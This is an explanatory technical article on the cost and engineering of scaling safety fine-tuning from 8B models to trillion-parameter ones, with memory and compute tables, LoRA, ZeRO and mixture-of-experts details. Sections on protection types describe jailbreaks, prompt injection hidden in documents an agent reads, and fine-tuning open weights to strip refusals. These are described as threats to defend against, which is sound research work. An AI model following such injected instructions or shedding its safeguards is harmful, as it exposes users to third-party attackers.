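# Scaling Safety Fine-Tuning from 7B to 70B Parameters and Beyond: Cost, Engineering and Evidence

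## Model size, safety fine-tuning and the question of transfer

Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests or resist manipulation. Researchers usually develop these methods on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are cheap to train and test. Many widely used models are ten to more than a hundred times larger. A method transfers across scale if it gives a comparable benefit at another model size, with a comparable loss of usefulness. Testing whether a method transfers to a large model is expensive because it requires training and attacking that model.

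### Parameters, tokens and two kinds of model

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Model size usually means the number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. An "8B" model has eight billion of them. Size in this sense doesn't include the amount of training text, which can also differ greatly between models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) uses two model families that show this difference. Pythia, a research family of up to 12B parameters, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which runs from 0.5B to 72B, was trained on 18 trillion.

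A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of them. Its layers contain many parallel blocks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Amazon released one such model, Ergo, in December 2026. According to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, each layer has 256 experts, of which the router activates eight per token, alongside one shared expert. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters in total, of which 55 billion, or 5%, are active. Model names often include both figures, so "375B-A23B" means 375 billion total parameters and 23 billion active ones. Total size largely determines how much memory a model needs, and active size largely determines how much arithmetic each token takes.

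### From pretraining to a safety-trained model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and shifts the model towards the better answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers mix and repeat these stages, and safety training can enter at any of them.

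Post-training, the stages of training that follow pretraining, can change a model a great deal without changing its size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's current flagship as a version of its earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

Two techniques recur in work on safety fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a form of preference training. Older methods first train a separate reward model to score answers; DPO works on the pairs directly. Let g be the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the probability of the good answer, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model, and let b be the same quantity for the bad answer. DPO minimises

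loss = −log σ(β(g − b)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. At the start g and b are both zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls as the gap between g and b widens. For safety the good answer might be a refusal and the bad one a harmful reply.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes fine-tuning cheaper. The developer freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices, A and B, beside each chosen weight matrix W. The model then computes with

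W + (α/r)·BA,

where r, the rank, sets how small the added matrices are and α sets how strongly they count. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers, a rank of 64 means training about 524,000 numbers, some 3% of the original.

### Three kinds of protection

"Safety" covers at least three different properties, and a method that provides one need not provide the others.

Refusing harmful requests is the most familiar safety behaviour. The adversary is the user, who wants help with something the developer has prohibited. Attempts to get round the refusal are called jailbreaks.

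In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in the web pages, emails or documents that an AI agent reads. Training a model to ignore these instructions protects the user from a third party. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) assumes a benign user and leaves jailbreaks out of scope. Its training data contains planted instructions that are harmless in themselves, such as a question about the origins of yoga inside a text about an omelette. Training a model only to refuse dangerous requests would not teach it to ignore that question, because it has to learn whose instructions to follow.

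Safety training most needs to survive later fine-tuning when a model's weights are public. Amazon (2026) advertises open weights as a way for customers to run a model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. Open weights also let anyone train away the model's refusals, and customers may weaken them by accident. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal states in ways that weaken its safety training. Resistance to tampering must therefore be tested after the model has been altered, whereas jailbreaks and prompt injections do not change the weights.

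### Measuring protection and its price

Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that make the model do what the attacker wants, and utility, which is how well the model performs ordinary, harmless tasks. Suppose an 8B model completes 70 of 100 harmless tasks and answers 120 of 200 harmful requests from attackers. Its utility is 70% and its attack success rate is 60%. After safety fine-tuning, it completes 69 of the tasks and answers only 10 of the harmful requests, so its utility falls to 69% and its attack success rate to 5%. Both numbers are needed because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

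Reported attack success rates depend on the counting rules. Howe and colleagues count only test cases that the model handled correctly before the attack, so as not to confuse a lack of robustness with a lack of ability. In the example above, suppose the undefended model would have answered 40 of the 200 harmful requests without an attack. Under this rule those 40 are excluded, and the attack success rate is 80 out of 160, or 50%, instead of the 60% given by the simpler count. The adjustment is bigger for models that refuse less before an attack, which can be the smaller ones. In their tests of Qwen2.5, the 0.5B model refused about 56% of harmful prompts before any attack and the 14B model 98%. On two of their benchmarks, Chen and colleagues try six attack techniques on each test case and count the attack as successful if any one of them works, which gives a higher rate than averaging over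 the six would.

A low success rate against static attacks, which are fixed in advance, is weak evidence of how a model will hold up against an adaptive attack, which is optimised against that particular defended model.

### Why researchers work at 7B to 8B, and where current models stand

An 8B model runs on a single data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the chip that does most AI computing), while Chen and colleagues use four to run their 70B model. Developing a defence widens this gap, because a published result usually requires many training runs with different settings, followed by attacks on each version. Even in a study of scale, Howe and colleagues stopped at 14B in the Qwen2.5 family because they lacked the computing power to go further, although the family goes up to 72B. For defences that train a model to ignore injected instructions, Chen and colleagues write that earlier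 academic work was evaluated mostly at 8B, while comparable industry defences are behind closed interfaces.

Meanwhile the largest open-weight models have grown to a few hundred times that size. Most of the figures below come from *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures*, a catalogue kept by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Those for Kimi K3.1 Pro come from TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

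| Model | Weights released | Type | Total | Active | Total size relative to 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | dense | 8B | 8B | 1× |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | dense | 30.7B | 30.7B | 4× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | dense | 70B | 70B | 9× |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | MoE | 117B | 5.1B | 15× |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | MoE | 671B | 37B | 84× |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | MoE | 1T | 32B | 125× |
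| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | MoE | 1.1T | 55B | 138× |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | MoE | 2.8T | 104B | 350× |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same dimensions as Kimi K3, which *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists as the largest open-weight release up to summer 2026, with 16 of 896 experts active per token. In a comparison dated 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked K3.1 Pro as the strongest open-weight model and calculated that, on the day its weights were released, it matched a closed model that was then 64 days old. Developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish parameter counts, so outsiders usually need open models to link a safety result to a known size.

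Developers still release small models. Raschka (2026), *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*, includes several of 3B to 30B among its 2026 additions, so a defence that works only at that scale is still useful. Dense models of about 70B are harder to find. Among the additions with a stated size, the two nearest to 70B are Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 (78B) and LongCat-Flash-Lite (68.5B), and both are MoE models. A researcher who wants to repeat an 8B experiment on a dense model of about 70B will probably use a Llama model from 2024.

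MoE designs also make "larger" ambiguous. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 350 times as many total parameters as an 8B model, but 13 times as many active ones. gpt-oss-120b has fewer active parameters than Llama 3 8B. Memory and computing time for MoE models follow known rules, but it is not obvious which count should predict how a safety method behaves.

### How transfer can fail

A developer could apply the defence from the example to a 70B model. At 8B, it cut the attack success rate from 60% to 5% and lowered utility by one point.

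The defence may protect the 70B model less, perhaps lowering the attack success rate only to 30%. The undefended 70B model may also be easier or harder to attack than the 8B one, which complicates the comparison. A fall from 90% to 35% and a fall from 60% to 5% are both 55-point improvements, but the first leaves the attacker with seven times as many successes. For anyone deciding whether to deploy the model, the remaining success rate is usually more useful than the size of the fall.

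The same safety fine-tuning may reduce utility more in a larger model. The attack success rate might again reach 5% while the model loses a quarter of its ordinary ability. This has happened with SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection that had a negligible reported loss of utility. When Chen and colleagues applied it to a 70B model, it seriously damaged the model's performance as an agent.

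A fine-tuning method that works on a small model may need different settings on a larger one. These settings include the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the LoRA rank and the number of passes through the data. Values that work at 8B can leave a larger model barely changed, or can damage it. The method may still be sound, but until somebody retunes it, the result looks the same as if the method gave weaker protection or did more damage at the larger size. Retuning requires repeated training runs on the large model, and even Chen and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, report that limited computing power restricted their tuning.

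If nobody can afford to test a safety fine-tuning method on a larger model, no result shows that it fails there, but a developer who adopts it at that size is still extrapolating from smaller models. A cheap static test can hide this gap because its score can be mistaken for evidence that the method transfers.

### Why one size does not settle the matter for another

Howe and colleagues found that robustness did not change smoothly with size in models without safety training. Larger models resisted attack better on some tasks and no better, or worse, on others, so a few experiments on small models may not be enough to predict how robust large ones will be. They also point out that an earlier study, which found a weak link between size and robustness, compared only three sizes, too few to establish a trend. Much of the evidence on defences comes from only two sizes, which cannot show whether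 a trend is linear.

Differences in ability also make it harder to predict a defence's side effects on a large model from tests on a small one. If the small model cannot navigate websites, for example, tests on it won't show that the defence destroys that skill. The damage appears only in a model that has the skill, and only if evaluators test for that skill.

It is also difficult to change size alone. Chen and colleagues could not afford to give models of several sizes identical post-training, so they compared released Llama models and assumed that Meta had trained these in similar ways. Even a family designed together can change architecture as its models get larger. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes dense models of 0.9B, 3.7B, 7B and 32B, followed by MoE models of 36B and 375B. If a defence worked on the 32B model and failed on the 375B one, the cause could be the size or the architecture.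 Separating the two effects would require training more of the larger, more expensive models.

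## Memory and computing time at 7B, 70B, 405B and one trillion parameters

Memory is usually the first limit a team meets when it repeats a 7B safety experiment on a larger model. If a run takes ten times longer than planned, the team can wait or pay for more hours, but a run that does not fit in GPU memory cannot start. Training takes much more memory than running the finished model because the software also stores several other numbers for every parameter.

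### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of examples and the software computes the loss. In the backward pass, the software works back through the layers and calculates each parameter's gradient, a measure of how a small change in that parameter would alter the loss. An optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. Adam, one of the most popular optimisers, keeps two running averages per parameter: the momentum, an average of recent gradients, and the variance, an average of their squares.

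Large-model developers usually train in mixed precision. They do the heavy arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, and keep the quantities that change slowly as 32-bit numbers, which take 4. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, count the following for each parameter:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the weight
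- 4 bytes for the momentum
- 4 bytes for the variance

The total is 16 bytes per parameter, of which the last 12 are optimiser state. The 32-bit copy of the weight is needed because fine-tuning changes weights by tiny amounts. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number that can be represented after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 has no effect. The 32-bit copy accumulates these small updates until they are large enough to change the 16-bit weight.

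| | 7B | 70B | 405B | 1T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 14 GB | 140 GB | 810 GB | 2,000 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 14 GB | 140 GB | 810 GB | 2,000 GB |
| Copy of the weights, 32-bit | 28 GB | 280 GB | 1,620 GB | 4,000 GB |
| Momentum and variance, 32-bit | 56 GB | 560 GB | 3,240 GB | 8,000 GB |
| Total | 112 GB | 1,120 GB | 6,480 GB | 16,000 GB |
| Minimum number of 80 GB GPUs | 2 | 14 | 81 | 200 |

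Servers usually hold eight GPUs, so these minimums work out to one server at 7B, two at 70B, 11 at 405B and 25 at one trillion parameters. Some newer GPUs have about twice as much memory, which roughly halves the counts.

Published memory totals differ because developers keep different things in memory. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (NVIDIA, 2026) allows 1,620 GB for the gradients of a 405B model, which means 32-bit gradients and a total of 18 bytes per parameter. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts ordinary fine-tuning of a 65B model at more than 780 GB, or about 12 bytes per parameter. A reasonable planning figure is 16 bytes per parameter, plus or minus 25%.

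### Activations

The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that each layer produces in the forward pass. The backward pass needs them, so they stay in memory until then. Their size depends on the batch as well as on the model. For models built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate the count of stored numbers as

12 × hidden dimension × layers × sequence length × batch size,

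where the hidden dimension is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. For the 1.5B version of GPT-2, with 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens, this comes to some 60 GB. The weights, gradients and optimiser state of the same model need only 24 GB.

For a fixed batch, activations grow more slowly than parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its model family, lists 32 layers with a hidden dimension of 4,096 at 8B, 80 layers with 8,192 at 70B, and 126 layers with 16,384 at 405B. By the formula, activations grow about fivefold from 8B to 70B, while parameters grow ninefold. Activations can still take up a lot of memory. NVIDIA puts them at about 5,575 GB for a 405B model with sequences of 8,000 tokens, close to the table's total of 6,480 GB. Training on short questions and refusals needs far less activation memory per example than training on an agent's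 transcript of tens of thousands of tokens.

Activation checkpointing reduces activation memory by keeping only some activations, such as the input to each layer, and recomputing the others when the backward pass reaches them. In the GPT-2 example, it cuts 60 GB to about 8 GB and adds about 33% more computation. Developers now often recompute selectively. For DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA recomputed only operations that use a lot of memory and little arithmetic, which saved 42 GB of the 131 GB of activations on each GPU. NVIDIA puts the extra computation of selective recomputation at under 5%.

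### Running a model, and the key-value cache

Running a model requires memory for its weights but not for gradients or optimiser state. At 16 bits, the weights take 2 bytes per parameter, so a 70B model needs 140 GB and fits on two 80 GB GPUs. A 405B model needs 810 GB, more than the 640 GB on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs, so Meta ran its 405B model across 16 GPUs in two servers. Storing every weight in 8 bits would take 405 GB and fit on one server.

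Meta's own 8-bit version quantises most of the feedforward weights, which make up roughly 325B of the 405B parameters, and leaves the attention weights at 16 bits. By that count the model takes about 490 GB, which also fits. Meta's engineers had to cap the scaling factors used in the conversion, because without the cap the model occasionally produced corrupted answers even though its benchmark scores stayed strong. They found it more informative than benchmarks to compare reward-model scores on 100,000 answers from the 8-bit and 16-bit versions. The same problem affects safety tests run on a quantised model to save hardware, since a good benchmark score doesn't show that its answers match those of the full model.

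Generating text also requires a key-value cache. A model writes one token at a time, and each new token draws on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. The memory per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

The 8B, 70B and 405B Llama 3 models all have 8 key-value heads per layer, with 128 numbers each. At 16 bits, the key-value cache takes 0.13 MB per token at 8B, 0.33 MB at 70B and 0.52 MB at 405B. One conversation that fills the 128,000-token context takes about 17, 43 and 68 GB respectively. Two 80 GB GPUs running a 70B model have 20 GB left after the weights, enough for about 61,000 tokens across all concurrent conversations. Four GPUs have room for about 550,000. The cache matters most when a model generates a lot of text, as in reinforcement learning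 and in tests with many attack attempts.

### How many models a training method keeps in memory

Supervised fine-tuning needs only the model in training, at 16 bytes per parameter. DPO also needs a frozen copy of the starting model, whose weights add 2 bytes per parameter, for a total of 18. Because the frozen copy never changes, a developer can run it over the dataset once, save its probabilities and unload it before training starts.

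Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually involves four models: the model being trained, a frozen copy of the starting model, a reward model, and a value model that predicts the score an unfinished answer will get. PPO also trains the value model. If all four are the same size, the two being trained each need 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and the other two each need 2.

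| Method | Models | Bytes per parameter | 7B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 trained | 16 | 112 GB | 1.1 TB | 6.5 TB |
| DPO | 1 trained, 1 frozen | 18 | 126 GB | 1.3 TB | 7.3 TB |
| PPO | 2 trained, 2 frozen | 36 | 252 GB | 2.5 TB | 14.6 TB |

Developers can reduce the PPO figure by using smaller reward and value models. Some newer algorithms need no value model. In 2025, for example, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* sampled several answers to each problem and compared each answer's score with the group's average. Its experiments also needed no reward model, because they used math problems and rewarded correct answers. All these algorithms still generate answers during training, so they need memory for the key-value cache.

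In 2024, Meta chose supervised fine-tuning and DPO for Llama 3 over more complex reinforcement learning, which it described as less stable and harder to scale. Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of post-training for models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Six FLOPs per parameter per token

A FLOP is one addition or multiplication. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so the pass costs about 2 FLOPs per parameter. The backward pass calculates gradients for the layer's inputs, to hand back to the layer before it, and gradients for the layer's weights. Each costs another 2. Training therefore takes about

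6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about 6 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter per token. For the pretraining of Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, this rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which matches the total Meta reports. The estimate leaves out part of the attention computation, which becomes significant for long sequences.

Suppose a safety dataset has 20,000 examples of 500 tokens and the developer goes through it three times, for 30 million tokens in all. In pretraining, Meta got about 400 trillion FLOPs per second from each H100 GPU, around 40% of the chip's peak. At that speed the cost would be:

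| Model | FLOPs per token | GPU-hours for 30 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 42 billion | 0.9 |
| 70B | 420 billion | 9 |
| 405B | 2,430 billion | 51 |
| 1T dense | 6,000 billion | 125 |

Fine-tuning runs are often less efficient. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured speeds from single digits to the low teens as a percentage of peak, partly because their runs split even small models across eight GPUs. At a tenth of peak speed, the 405B run takes about 200 GPU-hours, or less than three hours on 11 servers with 88 GPUs in total. Pretraining the same model took about 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, according to Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*. For a single safety fine-tuning run of this size, getting 88 connected GPUs at once is harder than paying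 for the GPU-hours.

Full activation checkpointing repeats the forward pass, which raises compute from 6 to 8 FLOPs per parameter per token, a 33% increase. DPO also uses about 8 when the frozen reference model runs during training, and it processes two answers for every prompt.

### Why LoRA saves more memory than computation

LoRA removes most of the 16 bytes per parameter, because only the small added matrices need gradients and optimiser state. The original weights stay frozen at 2 bytes each. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) cut the training memory for the 175B-parameter GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. Nearly all the remaining memory was frozen weights, which take up about 350 GB (175 billion × 2 bytes).

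For Llama 3 70B, adding rank-64 LoRA matrices to every attention and feedforward weight matrix adds about 830 million parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, these need 13 GB. With 140 GB of frozen weights, the total is about 153 GB, compared with 1,120 GB for full fine-tuning. Sebastian Raschka points out that the frozen model and the activations still have to be held in memory.

LoRA reduces computation much less than it reduces memory use. For a square weight matrix with N rows and columns, Thinking Machines count N² multiply-add operations per token for the forward pass, N² for the gradient of the inputs and N² for the gradient of the weights. LoRA avoids only the last. It still needs the gradient of the inputs to pass training signals back through the frozen layers to the small matrices in earlier ones. The small matrices add 6NR operations at rank R. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank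 64, the total drops from 50.3 million operations per token to 35.1 million, about 70% of the original.

The time saved can be smaller still. Hu and colleagues measured 32.5 tokens per second on each GPU for full fine-tuning and 43.1 for LoRA, so LoRA shortens training by about a quarter. O'Neill and colleagues found almost the same time per step for both, because their GPUs spent much of each step on work other than this arithmetic.

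Quantised LoRA, or QLoRA, shrinks the frozen weights as well. Dettmers and colleagues stored each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte, and reduced the memory for fine-tuning a 65B model from over 780 GB to under 48 GB. Four bits allow only 16 values, which the method spaces to suit the bell-shaped distribution that pretrained weights usually have. It scales each block of 64 weights separately so that an extreme weight reduces precision only within its own block. It also quantises the scaling factors, which saves about 3 GB at 65B. Each time a layer runs, the software converts its weights back to 16 bits and computes as usual, so QLoRA saves memory but does not reduce the main arithmetic.

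| Memory for weights and training state | 7B | 70B | 405B | 1T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 112 GB | 1,120 GB | 6,480 GB | 16,000 GB |
| LoRA, frozen weights at 16 bits | 14 GB | 140 GB | 810 GB | 2,000 GB |
| QLoRA, frozen weights at 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 35 GB | 203 GB | 500 GB |

The two LoRA rows leave out the added matrices and activations, so real runs use more memory. *FinLoRA* (2024) measured about 31 GB for an 8B model at 16 bits and 8 GB at 4 bits. A 70B model at 4 bits took about 43 GB, which fits on a single 80 GB GPU. Lowering the LoRA rank saves little memory once the base model is quantised. In a 7B example from Dettmers and colleagues, the frozen model took 5,048 MB and the LoRA parameters 26 MB.

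### How closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning

If LoRA gave weaker results than full fine-tuning, a defence trained with full fine-tuning at 8B and with LoRA at 70B could appear to fail because of the model's size when the training method was the cause. Recent comparisons suggest that the gap between the two methods is small on ordinary tasks, under certain conditions.

O'Neill and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on nine dense models from 0.6B to 32B, using four datasets from business customers. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons. LoRA recovered a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, and the gap showed no sign of growing in the larger models. On a 235B MoE model, the two losses differed by at most 0.016.

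Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets when it was applied to all the layers, including the feedforward layers, which hold most of the parameters. Applying LoRA only to the attention layers gave worse results, even with a similar number of trainable parameters. LoRA also fell behind when the dataset held more information than its small matrices could absorb, and in some settings when batches were large. In reinforcement learning, it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the training provides, since each answer's score carries about one bit. Ten thousand problems with 32 answers each provide about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA for an 8B model has 3 million parameters. Most safety datasets are small enough to fall within LoRA's limits.

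The learning rate can distort comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400M-parameter models to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points at conventional learning rates. For one of their two architectures, they also tuned both learning rates with the same search, and the methods were then equivalent. LoRA needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning, about 10 times higher according to Thinking Machines and about 33 times according to O'Neill and colleagues. O'Neill and colleagues also found that a single LoRA learning rate, 0.001, was close to the best for models from 0.6B to 32B and worked without retuning on MoE models of 80B and 235B. Three times that rate caused failures, mostly in the larger models.

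Two models with the same loss can still differ internally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. In a reinforcement-learning run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did and left the layers that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers unchanged. Such differences could affect how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data, which is where attackers look for weaknesses. Losses on customer tasks and scores on mathematics problems don't measure that behaviour. Alderete and colleagues did test unfamiliar inputs. On adversarial jailbreaks, their trained classifiers scored 8 to 23 points below an 8B model that had only been given instructions. The evidence makes LoRA a sensible way to train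 a defence at 70B, but separate attack tests are needed to show that the defence is equally robust under both methods.

### ZeRO and FSDP: sharding the training state

The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism. Every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes different examples, and then the GPUs average their gradients so that all copies make the same update. This speeds up training but saves no memory, because each GPU still needs all 16 bytes per parameter. ZeRO, short for Zero Redundancy Optimizer, removes the duplication in three stages. With N GPUs:

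1. Stage 1 divides the optimiser state. Each GPU keeps 1/N of it, updates that share of the parameters and sends the new weights to the others. Memory per GPU falls to 4 + 12/N bytes per parameter.
2. Stage 2 also divides the gradients. As each averaged gradient becomes available, only the GPU responsible for that parameter keeps it. Memory falls to 2 + 14/N bytes.
3. Stage 3 also divides the weights. Just before a layer runs, the GPUs collect its weights from one another, and they discard them afterwards. Memory falls to 16/N bytes.

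| Memory per GPU | Data parallelism only | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B on 8 GPUs | 112 GB | 39 GB | 26 GB | 14 GB |
| 70B on 64 GPUs | 1,120 GB | 293 GB | 155 GB | 18 GB |
| 405B on 256 GPUs | 6,480 GB | 1,639 GB | 832 GB | 25 GB |
| 1T on 1,024 GPUs | 16,000 GB | 4,012 GB | 2,014 GB | 16 GB |

At 7B, stage 1 is enough on 80 GB GPUs. At 70B, stage 2 cannot work on its own, however many GPUs the team adds, because every GPU holds the full 140 GB of weights. Stage 3 needs at least 14 GPUs. With 16, each GPU holds 70 GB, which leaves little room for activations. With 32, each holds 35 GB.

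Stage 3 requires more communication. In plain data parallelism, each GPU transfers about two numbers per parameter per step, one while the GPUs add up their gradients and one while they share the result. Stages 1 and 2 transfer the same amount. Stage 3 transfers three numbers per parameter, because it collects the weights for the forward pass, collects them again for the backward pass, and then adds up the gradients. With 16-bit numbers at 70B, each GPU transfers 420 GB per step instead of 280 GB.

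Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) applies the same idea and lets developers choose how much to divide. For Llama 3, Meta divided the optimiser state and gradients but kept each layer's collected weights in memory after the forward pass. This used more memory but avoided collecting the weights again for the backward pass.

### Tensor and pipeline parallelism

With enough GPUs, ZeRO stage 3 could hold a model of almost any size, but each GPU needs at least one example of its own in every step. Training a trillion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs would therefore use at least 1,024 examples per step. The dataset of 20,000 examples would give only about 20 updates per pass, too few for most fine-tuning. Rajbhandari and colleagues give overly large batches as one reason to combine ZeRO with methods that split the model's computation for each example across several GPUs. Another is that the activations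 of a very large model may not fit on one GPU.

Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across GPUs. Each GPU multiplies the input by its part of the matrix, and the GPUs combine their results before the computation can continue. They do this several times in every layer, so they need very fast connections. Links within a server are typically five to ten times faster than links between servers, so developers usually keep tensor parallelism within one server. Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40B model this way across two servers and reached less than 5% of the hardware's peak speed.

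Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different GPUs. One group of GPUs runs the first layers and passes its results to the next group. Much less data has to move, so this works between servers. However, some GPUs sit idle at the start and end of each step, while the pipeline fills and empties. Developers reduce this idle time by dividing each batch into micro-batches that go through the pipeline one after another. In a simple schedule with S stages and M micro-batches, the ratio of idle to useful time is (S − 1)/M. With 16 stages, it is 47% for 32 micro-batches and 12% for 128. Keeping idle time low in a long pipeline therefore requires large batches, which in some settings hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning.

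Meta combined these methods to pretrain the 405B model. It split each matrix across the eight GPUs of a server and the layers across 16 pipeline stages, so one copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs. Meta ran 64 or 128 copies with data parallelism. For sequences of 131,072 tokens, it also divided each sequence among 16 GPUs (context parallelism). When training the added image-processing layers for the 8B and 70B models, Meta found that combining data and tensor parallelism was most efficient and that pipeline parallelism brought no gain.

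A safety team can therefore fine-tune a 7B model on one server with FSDP alone, or on one GPU with LoRA. At 70B, full fine-tuning needs at least two servers with stage 3 or FSDP, and tensor parallelism inside each server can help with long examples. LoRA at 70B fits on one server. Full fine-tuning at 405B takes at least 11 servers, and the team will probably also need tensor and pipeline parallelism.

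### Mixture-of-experts models and expert parallelism

An MoE model needs memory for all its parameters because the router may send the next token to any expert. Full fine-tuning also keeps gradients and optimiser state for every expert. Computation scales with the number of active parameters, at about 6 FLOPs per active parameter for each token.

| | Total | Active | Training memory at 16 bytes | FLOPs per token |
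|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 70B | 1.1 TB | 420 billion |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671B | 37B | 10.7 TB | 222 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 1T | 32B | 16 TB | 192 billion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T | 104B | 44.8 TB | 624 billion |

DeepSeek-V3 needs almost ten times as much training memory as the dense 70B model but about half the arithmetic per token. Its training time falls by less than its arithmetic does, because its many small experts require many small matrix multiplications, which use a GPU inefficiently. NVIDIA found that matrix multiplication, the useful part of the work, took about 70% of the running time in a dense 405B model and under 50% in DeepSeek-V3.

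Expert parallelism places whole experts on different GPUs, whereas tensor parallelism would cut their small matrices into even smaller pieces. With 256 experts per layer spread over 64 GPUs, each GPU holds four. In each MoE layer, every token is sent to the GPUs that hold its experts, and the results are sent back. Unless engineers optimise this exchange, it can take up to 60% of training time in a model like DeepSeek-V3. Attention layers have no experts, so they still need one of the other methods. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* breaks down the memory DeepSeek-V3 would need on 256 GPUs with four pipeline stages and 64-way expert parallelism. Each GPU would still need almost 200 GB before any savings on activations.

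LoRA saves less memory on MoE models if every expert gets its own pair of small matrices. O'Neill and colleagues applied rank-64 LoRA to all the linear layers of an 80B model with 3.3B active parameters, which added about 8.9B trainable parameters. At 16 bytes each, these would need 142 GB, nearly as much as the frozen model. Thinking Machines kept the added matrices small by dividing the rank by the number of active experts.

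These fine-tuning runs also give a first indication of which parameter count to use when comparing MoE and dense models. O'Neill and colleagues found that three MoE models each reached about the loss expected of a dense model whose size was the geometric mean of the MoE model's total and active parameter counts (the square root of their product). For a model with 235B total and 22B active parameters, the equivalent dense model would have about 72B. They measured loss on customer tasks, and safety training may follow a different pattern.

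For the largest open models, even quantised LoRA needs more than one server. At 4 bits, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 1.4 TB, which requires 18 GPUs with 80 GB each, although the model needs only about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token as a dense 70B model.

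## What goes wrong in training runs above 100B parameters

A run that fits in memory can still stop, slow down or produce a damaged model. The risk grows with the number of GPUs, because they run in sync and a fault in one usually stalls the rest. The most detailed public records come from pretraining, which uses far more GPUs than fine-tuning, but a fine-tuning team can scale the failure rates down to its own cluster. Reinforcement learning has further problems because it combines training with large-scale text generation.

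### How often hardware stops a run

Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of pretraining Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs. It had planned 47 of them, for work such as firmware upgrades, and the other 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, including about 59% to faults in GPUs or their memory. Software handled nearly all the restarts automatically, and the cluster still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

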